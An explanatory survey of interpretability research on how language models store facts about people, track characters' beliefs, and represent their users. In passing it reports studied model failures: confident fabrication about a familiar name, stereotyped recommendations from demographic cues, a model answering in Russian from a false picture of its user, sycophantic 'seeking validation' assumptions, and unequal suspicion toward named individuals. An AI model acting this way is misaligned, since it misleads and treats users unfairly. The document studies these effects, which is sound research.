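Switching off the Kobe Bryant feature showed that it contributed to two different answers, but not how. A component can matter to every answer about a person without holding any information about them. Suppose two components activate whenever Bob's name appears, and switching off either one ruins all the model's answers about him. One sends its output to components for his town, his job and his dog. The other only suppresses a component that would otherwise make the model say "I don't know." Switching them off doesn't distinguish them, so an analyst has to find out what activates each one and which components read its output.

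### The Space Needle under noise

Researchers began by tracing facts through whole layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answers "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the tokens of the name, and the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation to its value from the first run. The effect of that activation is

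effect = P("Seattle" with noise and the restored activation) − P("Seattle" with noise).

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the neurons' contributions had a larger effect (6.6 points) than attention's (1.6 points). Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers respond to a name by adding stored facts about its subject to the stream.

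That leaves open how the model picks the one fact a question asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues investigated this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the last token of the prompt could not attend to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the words that specify the question, in earlier layers, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. They also converted the stream at the name into the words it most favoured. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

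Geva and colleagues propose that the last token of a name gathers many facts about its subject. Information about the question reaches the final token of the prompt, where attention heads extract the fact that answers it. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. In a prompt such as "Joe Montana plays the sport of", the name comes before the question, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the information gathered at "Montana" can't depend on the question. This makes the residual stream at a person's name a good place to look for the model's information about them. The layers that gather this information aren't specific to that person, though, since they also gather Carol's facts at Carol's name.

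Research since 2025 has kept this outline but changed much of the detail. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on several families of models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the earlier account, but in Qwen models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the neurons. Restoring early attention in Qwen had a large effect, while severing it had hardly any. The researchers resolved this discrepancy with a stronger intervention that blocked the output of five layers at once.

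It has also become less clear where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues had supported their account by rewriting one layer's weights so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. But the layers where such edits work best are often not the ones that causal tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues found that recalling a fact takes several layers, and they suggest the mismatch arises because an edit can succeed at any step the recall has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. So if editing one layer changes the model's output about Bob, that is weak evidence that the layer held its model of him.

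*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows how simple gathering and extraction can be in principle. In a transformer with a single layer, each subject's starting list of numbers was a sum of patterns for all its attributes, and a few neurons used the question to select one attribute. The list needs only on the order of R × log N numbers to store R attributes for each of N subjects. In such a network, the model of Bob would be a sum like "Leeds + plumber + owns a dog". However, the experiments paired subjects with attributes at random, so the facts lacked the regularities of real ones.

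### Building a graph for one prompt

Causal tracing identifies layers and tokens, while an attribution graph identifies features and shows which of them drive which others. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose features read from the residual stream and learn to reproduce what the original neurons add to it. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only redescribes activations that the model has already computed, a transcoder replaces the neurons' computation, so researchers can follow influence through it from one feature to the next.

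The transcoder makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also hold attention fixed at its values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, and influences between features simply add up:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

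A feature becomes active if the influences on it add up to more than its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. An algorithm prunes the graph to the features and connections that most affect the answer, and the researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups. The graph describes only the replacement model, so the researchers test it by suppressing or activating a group of features in the original model and checking whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

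In one example, an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph has two main routes, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and one from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either route made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other route. The "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature for "Michael", one for the two names together, some for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

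### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it replies, with an apology, that it can't find a record of him. But when given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, outside the chat format, it continues with "Pickleball". Its training as an assistant evidently added something that prevents such guesses.

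In the graph for Batkin, the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so it seems to be on by default in any conversation. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default for any name, activate it further. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The Jordan features also promote "basketball" through a separate path. An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features and would omit the suppressed group, so the researchers found it by comparing the two prompts.

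The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of zero to show how the influences on a "can't answer" feature might add up. Its last column is for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

| Influence from | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Unknown name | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Known name or answer | 0 | −12 | −7 |
| Total | +9 | −6 | −1 |
| The model | declines | answers | answers |

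When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, the real model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model did not have the fact the user wanted. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project.

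The intervention on Batkin reveals the most about what the "known" features contain. When the researchers activated these features in the question about him, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. If the features had carried facts about Jordan, the model would probably have answered basketball. They seem only to let the model answer. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

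Other interventions were less successful. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although the graph suggests it should. The researchers had to push features far beyond their normal activations to get any interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Recognising someone without knowing anything about them

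Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they then calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

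A feature active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers calculated each feature's score separately for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This method favours features that respond regardless of who or what the name refers to, whereas the search for entity cells targeted neurons tied to one name. The resulting "known" feature responded to both LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The "unknown" feature responded to the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

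Activating the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost every question, and removing its direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Activating the "known" feature had a weaker effect but could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also reduced the attention that later heads paid to a name, even a well-known one, most of all in the heads that extract facts. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with a random direction of the same strength.

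A signal that a name is familiar can therefore affect every answer about a person while holding no facts about them. The usual control, a set of questions about Carol, exposes such a signal only if the model has learned facts about her too. Otherwise the model would decline to answer questions about her whether or not an analyst suppressed the signal, and the signal would look specific to Bob. A better test is to activate the component at a stranger's name. The model should then give Bob's town and job if the component holds facts about him, or confident guesses if it only signals familiarity.

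Connections between features can also help identify which ones represent a particular person. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, the features for Jordan get their input from his name and influence both the "known" features and "basketball". Features for any other famous person should influence the same "known" features.

A graph for one prompt can't show how many other names activate a feature, or how many different facts depend on it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) built graphs for five differently worded prompts per entity, and the same features recurred across prompts at rates well above chance. Many early-layer features were common to different entities, while later-layer features were more specific. But all five prompts for an entity had the same answer, so a feature that recurred might represent the answer rather than the entity.

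*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared how well four Polish language models recognize athletes' names with how much they know about the athletes. Each model was asked about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In every model, a probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the famous athletes, and the larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Some of the failures were answers cut short by a length limit, but even under more lenient marking the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. An analyst could therefore find that the smallest model responds strongly to the footballer Robert Lewandowski's name but has very little reliable information about him.

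Across 2,520 answers, most of them about obscure or invented athletes, these models also refused only twice and hedged once. Their signal that a name was unfamiliar was easy to read, but they did not use it to hold back. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a different result for Google's Gemma-4-12B, which does sometimes refuse. Shifting its activations one way along a single familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Whether a familiarity signal affects what a model says therefore depends on what the model has learned to connect it to.

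### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Ameisen and colleagues give several partial measures of how much of a model's computation a graph leaves unexplained, but no single number measures all of it.

| Measure | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| Next tokens on which the uncorrected replacement disagrees with the 18-layer model | about 50% |
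| Error in reproducing what Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons add | 21.7% |
| Inputs to important features that come from error nodes, in one example | 20% |
| Influence on the answer that starts at error nodes, in the same example | 39% |
| Inputs unaccounted for after standard pruning, in another example | 30% |

The first figure comes from fairly hard cases, because the researchers excluded tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. The 39% is higher than the 20% because an error early in a chain counts against everything that follows from it. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building such graphs, reports better scores on the small open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, equivalent to about 5% and 20% on those two measures.

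The part that a graph explains can still misrepresent how the model works. A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, so it can replace a long chain of steps with a single one. For one prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps through features for the city, while the cross-layer graph had only features in layer 1. A direct connection from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" might likewise stand for several steps in the original model.

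In Gemma 2, the "unknown" feature changed how much later attention heads attended to the name. An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can show information moving from "Jordan" to the answer, but not why the heads attended to "Jordan".

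## A chatbot's internal picture of its user

An analyst can trace the answer "basketball" back to features for Michael Jordan because the prompt names him. A chatbot's user rarely gives a name, and the chatbot would hardly ever recognise it, so researchers look inside the chatbot for what it has inferred about the user from the conversation.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* used linear probes to read a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dashboard beside the conversation showed the estimates as they changed, and users could override them.

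An override steers the chatbot along a probe's direction. The researchers trained two sets of probes. For the reading probes, they added words such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and took the activations at the end of that phrase. For the control probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message. The reading probes were more accurate, but the control probes were better at changing the chatbot's answers. A plausible explanation is that the added words set the model up to name an age, whereas at the end of the user's message it is set up to write its reply.

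### Editing the age or stating it

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. Editing these directions while the chatbots answered 120 requests had the same effect on the output as stating the corresponding fact about the user in the prompt. When they gradually raised the direction for socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested also changed gradually.

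This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model can use the direction as it would use a plain statement. But the researchers measured separately how a user's words change the probe's reading and how an edit changes the reply. Both effects could be real even if the user's words normally influenced the reply by some other route. For example, a question about playground games might lead the model to suggest children's films because the two topics are associated. To rule this out, an analyst has to remove the direction while leaving the user's words in place.

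The training conversations are another weak point, because a probe learns whatever its training examples have in common, which may not be what its label names. Labelled conversations with real users are scarce, so Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT and LLaMa play users of different kinds. The resulting probes still identified the gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy, although differences in men's and women's word choice might be enough to explain this, as they nearly were in *How High Is 0.6?*. Chen and colleagues also had to drop a non-binary category, because the generated conversations and the probes trained on them mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation.

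### When the chatbot is wrong about the user

Suppose a chatbot represents Bob, a retired plumber, as a teenager. A good probe for the chatbot's picture of Bob should output "teenager", because that picture will shape the reply. If researchers train the probe on users' real ages, they will count this output as a mistake, even though the analyst is looking for the system's belief about the user, which may be false.

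Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, therefore use what they call the model's revealed belief, the one it acts on. They add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence, and a second language model judges from the reply what the chatbot assumed. If the chatbot sends Bob to an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that he lives in Japan.

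The added question can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For gender, they settled on two requests that worked reasonably well on the smaller model, a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and an obituary. They kept only the conversations in which both responses gave the same gender.

### Passing a belief through 128 numbers

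Belief Self-Distillation measures a model's belief about its user with multiple-choice questions, and learns to read and write that belief in one procedure. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) first give a model a conversation and ask it about the user, for example whether they have a school or a university education. They record the probability of each option and average it over different wordings of the question and different orders of the options. This average, b, is the belief that the method tries to reproduce. They do this for 13 attributes, including income, emotional state and trust in AI.

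They then run a copy of the model, the teacher, on the conversation alone. At one layer, they take the residual stream h at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers, and a matrix A compresses it to 128:

v = A·h(teacher).

Another copy, the student, receives the question about the user but never the conversation. A second matrix, B, expands the 128 numbers back to the size of the stream, and the researchers add the result to the student's stream at the same layer:

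h(student, new) = h(student) + B·v.

The student now answers the question with its own probabilities, b̂. Anything it knows about the user must have come through v. Training leaves both copies of the model unchanged and adjusts only A and B, to make the student's answers match the belief:

loss = average over conversations and attributes of Σ b(x) · log( b(x) / b̂(x) ),

where the sum runs over the options x. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the belief is 80% university and 20% school, a student that answers 50% and 50% has a loss of 0.19. At 70% and 30%, the loss is 0.03.

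The training data were about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations with chatbots and half adversarial prompts from a safety dataset.

To steer from "man" to "woman", the researchers take the difference between the average v for each and write it into the stream through B. They then count how many of the model's multiple-choice answers change to the intended one. The table compares these results with those from the same subtraction on the raw stream and from a random vector of the same size.

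| Model | Steering through the 128 numbers | Steering on the raw stream | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Probes read attributes no better from the 128 numbers than from the raw stream. For Llama, they score 0.67 on the 128 numbers and 0.70 on the raw stream, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random vectors score 0.32. As with the dashboard, how well an analyst can read an attribute from a set of numbers is a poor predictor of how well they can change it by editing those numbers.

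Part of the advantage in steering is unsurprising, because training adjusted B to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the test uses the same kind of question. Nobody trained the raw stream's direction for that purpose. A fairer comparison keeps v and the steering direction and replaces only B with a random matrix. The trained B did better for 85 of the 86 pairs of values in Llama, so where the belief enters the stream clearly matters. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changes the hero of a story or a film recommendation. They also found that a model's picture of its user can affect whether it refuses a request.

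In Llama, steering one attribute flipped it 78% of the time, but also flipped the other 12 attributes at an average rate of 37%. Some of this may be sensible, since a change in the model's estimate of the user's wealth might reasonably change its estimate of their education. But the directions for trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and two other attributes were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means the same direction), so editing "trust" also edits "tolerance".

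### "Hi! I don't have much money."

Many earlier probes were trained on messages in which users say what they are. Holmov and colleagues built such examples by putting a sentence like the one above before an unrelated task. In Llama, probes trained on these explicit cues scored 0.99 on other explicit cues but 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on the beliefs from natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit cues.

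The researchers conclude that a model may represent a stated attribute differently from one it infers in an ordinary conversation. But the fall from 0.99 to 0.43 may have a simpler cause. Each value of an attribute had only four fixed wordings, and the test changed the task after the cue but not the cue itself, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising those four sentences. Either way, an analyst can't assume that a probe that works on stated attributes will also read what a chatbot has inferred about Bob.

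### Kwanzaa, slang and film recommendations

Research on implicit personalization, in which a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's apparent background although the user never stated it, includes the missing experiment, which removes the direction but keeps the words. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

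For each pair, they subtracted the neutral conversation's activations from those of the conversation with cues. The larger the difference, the more the recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues that the user was White changed them in none, perhaps because the neutral recommendations already suited a White user.

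Yan and colleagues averaged these differences over many conversations to get a direction for race, gender or age. They then ablated that direction while the model wrote its recommendations, to remove the cue's influence. Their strongest setting subtracted five times as much of the direction as the stream contained, so it also pushed the stream the opposite way.

When conversations with Mistral-7B contained cues for both race and gender, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 0.169, or 0.85 of a film in each list of five. The share of race-stereotyped films barely changed (0.004). But in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction from conversations with cues for race and age lowered the stereotyped share for both, by 0.13 and 0.10. The targeted share fell significantly in seven of 18 such tests, and the other share stayed the same in only three of those seven.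 In the one comparison that tested a random direction, removing it had almost no effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drops. Telling the model to ignore the user's demographics usually reduced stereotyping less, and in Mistral it sometimes increased it.

In the successful cases, then, a cue seems to influence the reply through the direction the analysts found, but it is less certain what that direction represents. A mention of Kwanzaa gives the model information about the user and also makes Kwanzaa a topic of the conversation, and either could change the films in the reply. Yan and colleagues say their design can't separate the two, and they don't claim that the model first works out who the user is. One test would be to have the user mention a neighbour who celebrates Kwanzaa. If the direction is just as strong and the films change just as much, the direction represents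 the topic and not the user.

### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. *LatentQA* introduced a more flexible tool, a second language model that takes in the chatbot's activations and answers open-ended questions about them. An analyst can ask it what job the chatbot has inferred for the user, without having to specify candidates such as "plumber" in advance.

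Choi and colleagues trained decoders of this kind for Llama-3.1 models. They wrote background instructions stating a fact about the chatbot's user, such as that he exercises a few times a month, and followed them with a question whose answer should depend on that fact, such as how many calories to eat. They kept an example only if the chatbot's reply reflected the fact. The decoder then had to report the fact using only the activations at the user's question. It did not receive the activations at the instructions, where the fact is stated explicitly.

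The researchers also tested the decoder on real conversations whose users had reported their gender. For the smaller model, the decoder matched the user's real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot directly. As intended, the decoder matched the chatbot's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, and did so better than a probe trained on users' real genders. For the larger model, the decoder matched users' real gender 47% of the time, while asking the chatbot gave the right answer 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the form of the question.

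Here too, a decoder that reads an attribute accurately may not be as useful for steering. The researchers changed the chatbot's activations until the decoder's output switched to a different attribute, then checked whether the chatbot's behaviour changed to match. It usually did when the decoder used activations from every layer. A decoder that used only a single middle layer was about as accurate, but changing the activations to switch its output from one gender to the other affected the chatbot's behaviour much less.

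### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge and stereotypes. If Bob mentions his favourite kimchi stew, the decoder might recover the word "kimchi" from the chatbot's activations and infer that Bob is Korean, even if the chatbot had not made that inference.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that this is a serious possibility. They used a common benchmark in which a decoder reports facts from a model's activations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A LatentQA decoder for Llama averaged 0.64, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the original text and the question. For a second model, Ministral, the version without activations scored higher, 0.68 against 0.61. Li and colleagues could also reconstruct much of the original text from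 the activations and answer many of the questions from the reconstruction. When a decoder contained a fact that the target model lacked, it often reported that fact.

A decoder's correct answer is therefore only weak evidence about the chatbot on its own. A better test changes the activations while keeping the text the same. Choi and colleagues found 14 neurons that influence whether Llama treats a user as French. When they raised the activity of these neurons during a message with cues for another country, the chatbot became more likely to write "France" as the user's country, and the decoder's answer changed with it. They had never trained the decoder on such edits. The decoder can't have been relying on the message alone, but it might have reported any strong trace of France in the activations, even one that didn't concern the user.

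*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses another method to limit what a decoder can add. The activations first pass through a layer in which only a few concepts can be active at a time. The decoder has to answer from those concepts, so the analyst can inspect the ones behind an answer. These decoders also report users' attributes accurately.

### The user who seemed to be Russian

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no question at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers score as

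fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations).

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect guess would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers used one of these on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker even before it reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they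 found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The model had learned to look for signs that a user writing good English was a native speaker of another language.

It is a convincing example of a false picture of a user, mainly because the evidence goes beyond the descriptions. It also helps that the mention of Russian was unprompted. A decoder asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" could produce a plausible yes from the hint in the question.

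The descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. If descriptions at several tokens in Bob's conversation mentioned manual work, and only one said that he lives in Leeds, an analyst should take the manual work seriously and ignore Leeds. However, the researchers based these rules on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They have no equivalent check for claims about what the model believes.

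An analyst can test such a claim by editing the description. The researchers have the second model rebuild the activation from both the original and the edited description, then steer with the difference between the two results. In an experiment on rhymes, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes, and the steering worked about half the time. For Bob, the analyst would change "plumber" to "lawyer" and see whether the advice changed in ways that suit a lawyer.

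### Bob, or anyone who writes like Bob

If Carol typed exactly what Bob typed, and no account details or memory distinguished them, the network would have the same activations for both, so no test could show that a component was about one of them and not the other. It is more useful to ask whether the chatbot's picture of Bob contains anything particular to him beyond a few settings such as "male, older, school education".

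The settings can change on slight evidence. In *What gives you away*, adding a word or phrase about price changed the estimate of the user's socioeconomic status in 27% of pairs. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed it in 6 of 10 cases, and budget words such as "cheapest" in 1 of 16. Anyone who asks for a five-star hotel is likely to get the same adjustment.

The 13 attributes in Belief Self-Distillation allow about 2.8 million combinations. If a billion people used the chatbot and were spread evenly over the combinations, each combination would describe about 360 of them. People cluster, so the common combinations would describe far more. The 128 numbers have room for finer distinctions, but they are trained only to help answer questions about the 13 attributes. The numbers are also much the same for everyone. Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the representation varies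 between users, and they treat the rest as a default user. Their probes describe this default user as male, European, middle-income and apolitical. The default depends on the method, though, because when Llama wrote stories about its user, the hero was nearly always female.

A chatbot's picture of its user can go beyond demographics and still fit many people. In *Verbalizing LLMs’ assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models state their assumptions about users. For questions such as "am I in the wrong?", the most common two-word phrase in those assumptions was "seeking validation". That phrase describes what a user wants at the moment, and the same user might want a blunt answer an hour later.

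Some evidence points the other way. Yan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the change in activations that two cues cause together from the changes that each causes alone. The average fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 when the single-cue changes came from the same conversation and 0.10 when they came from a different conversation of the same kind. Most of a cue's effect inside the model is therefore specific to the conversation, and a general setting for race or age is only the small part that many conversations share. But much of the specific part may concern the conversation's topic and wording rather than the person.

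A better test would use two users who match on all 13 attributes but differ in other details. Suppose Bob has mentioned a walnut allergy and Carol hasn't. If an analyst patches the suspected component from Bob's conversation into Carol's, and the chatbot starts leaving walnuts out of her recipes, the component holds information about Bob beyond those attributes. If only the tone of the advice changes, the component probably holds only the attributes.

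The test could easily come out negative even for a chatbot that uses many facts about Bob. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to collect everything about Bob in one place. Information about his allergy can stay in the residual stream at the word "walnut" until he asks for a recipe and an attention head retrieves it. The chatbot would then respond to Bob as an individual without having a single component that is its model of him. If an analyst did find a candidate component, they would also have to check that it marks an attribute as the user's and not the assistant's.

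Another approach is to change the user partway through, as with the partners in the cooking game. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* studies how quickly a chatbot adapts when this happens. A commenter pointed to a result in which the probe predicted "child" for nearly everyone, and suspected that the probe was responding to the topic and the wording of the added question. If so, the probe couldn't show whether the chatbot's picture had changed along with the user.

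The clearest evidence that a chatbot can treat a user as an individual comes from tests with people it read about in training. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the user's email address and a short note with the user's name and background. They compared 70 well-known people in AI with invented "twins" who had the same employers but unknown names. When asked to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident with the well-known people than with ordinary users. The twins had a similar but smaller effect, so the employer explains part of the difference.

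The effect varied widely between people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence fell by 5 points. On borderline requests, the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell as suspicious than it was an ordinary user, and 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious. A single setting for "famous AI researcher" can't produce opposite effects, although finer types such as "safety researcher" and "critic of AI" might. In GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th. Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour, so nobody yet knows whether a component for Askell produced her result, or whether that component resembles the neurons and features that respond to famous names.

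## How a language model stores what each character believes

Most characters in a story are new to a language model, just as most users are new to a chatbot. Characters are easier to study than users because the analyst who writes the story decides exactly what each character has seen.

Researchers first looked for characters' beliefs with probes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed each story. Probes could detect whether the statement was true from many attention heads in Mistral-7B, but only a small group in the middle layers let them detect whether the protagonist believed it, with above 80% accuracy.

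The researchers then steered these heads while the model answered questions about protagonists with false beliefs. Without steering, the model got 33% of these questions right. Steering along the direction for the protagonist's belief gave a score of 30%. Steering along a direction for "the protagonist believes this and it is false" raised the score to 66%, but lowered the score for protagonists with true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Van Duijn and colleagues note later evidence that such representations are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

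The model therefore distinguishes a character's view from the facts. But the probes were trained on stories about many protagonists, so their directions aren't specific to Noor. The probes also don't show how the model works out who believes what.

### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that computation with a set of stories called CausalToM. (ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think.) In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the instructions given to the model, characters know only about actions they performed or could observe. In the simplest version, neither sees the other act, so the model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains and "unknown" when asked what he believes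 the cup contains.

The researchers wrote new stories because they needed to change one detail without making the rest of the story incoherent. In one existing story, someone opens a gate and releases floodwater, and what follows makes no sense if the gate stays closed. The researchers built their new set of stories, CausalToM, from four templates, which they filled from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

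Their main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answered 95% of questions correctly when neither character could see the other, and 92% when the story said who could see whom. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% and 31%. The researchers ran their experiments only on stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Their method, causal abstraction, tests a proposed account of a whole computation. The analyst writes an algorithm that solves the task and proposes where the network stores each of its variables. The analyst then runs both the algorithm and the network on an original story, using a second story as a donor. In the algorithm, the analyst sets one variable to the value it has for the donor story, and makes the same swap in the network by ordinary patching at that variable's proposed location. If the proposal is right, the algorithm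 and the network should give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong for both stories.

The score is called interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = pairs of stories on which network and algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs tested.

Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs for each test and repeated the swap at every layer. If the network and the algorithm agree on 76 of the 80 pairs, the score is 0.95. Researchers disagree about how much a high score proves.

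Some swaps replaced the whole residual stream at a token, and others replaced only a subspace of it:

h(new) = P·h(donor) + (I − P)·h(original).

Here P keeps only the part of a list that lies in the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. The researchers found each subspace by training on 80 examples, looking for the smallest subspace that made the network give the algorithm's answer.

### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

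The algorithm begins by giving every character, container and content an ordering ID that marks it as the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object, and beer is the first "state". These IDs would be the same if the story were about Priya, a jar and some soup.

The idea comes from earlier work on binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that models link an entity to its attribute with a matching pair of ID vectors. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) then found a subspace that mainly encodes order and showed that it causally determines which attribute the model assigns to each entity.

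Prakash and colleagues found that Llama uses ordering IDs in an operation they call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where an attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to a coat and gives the other half to the coat's owner. The network makes two copies of a reference such as "first character". One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream of an earlier token, next to some information called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token scores the earlier one:

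score = (Q × stream at the later token) · (K × stream at the earlier token),

where Q and K are matrices that the head learned in training. If the pointer matches the address, the score is high and the head copies the payload to the later token.

Llama answers the question about Bob's bottle with two lookbacks, both from the last token of the prompt to the word "beer" in the story.

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
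|---|---|---|
| Address at "beer" | first character, first object | first state |
| Pointer at the last token | first character, first object | first state |
| Payload | first state | the word "beer" |

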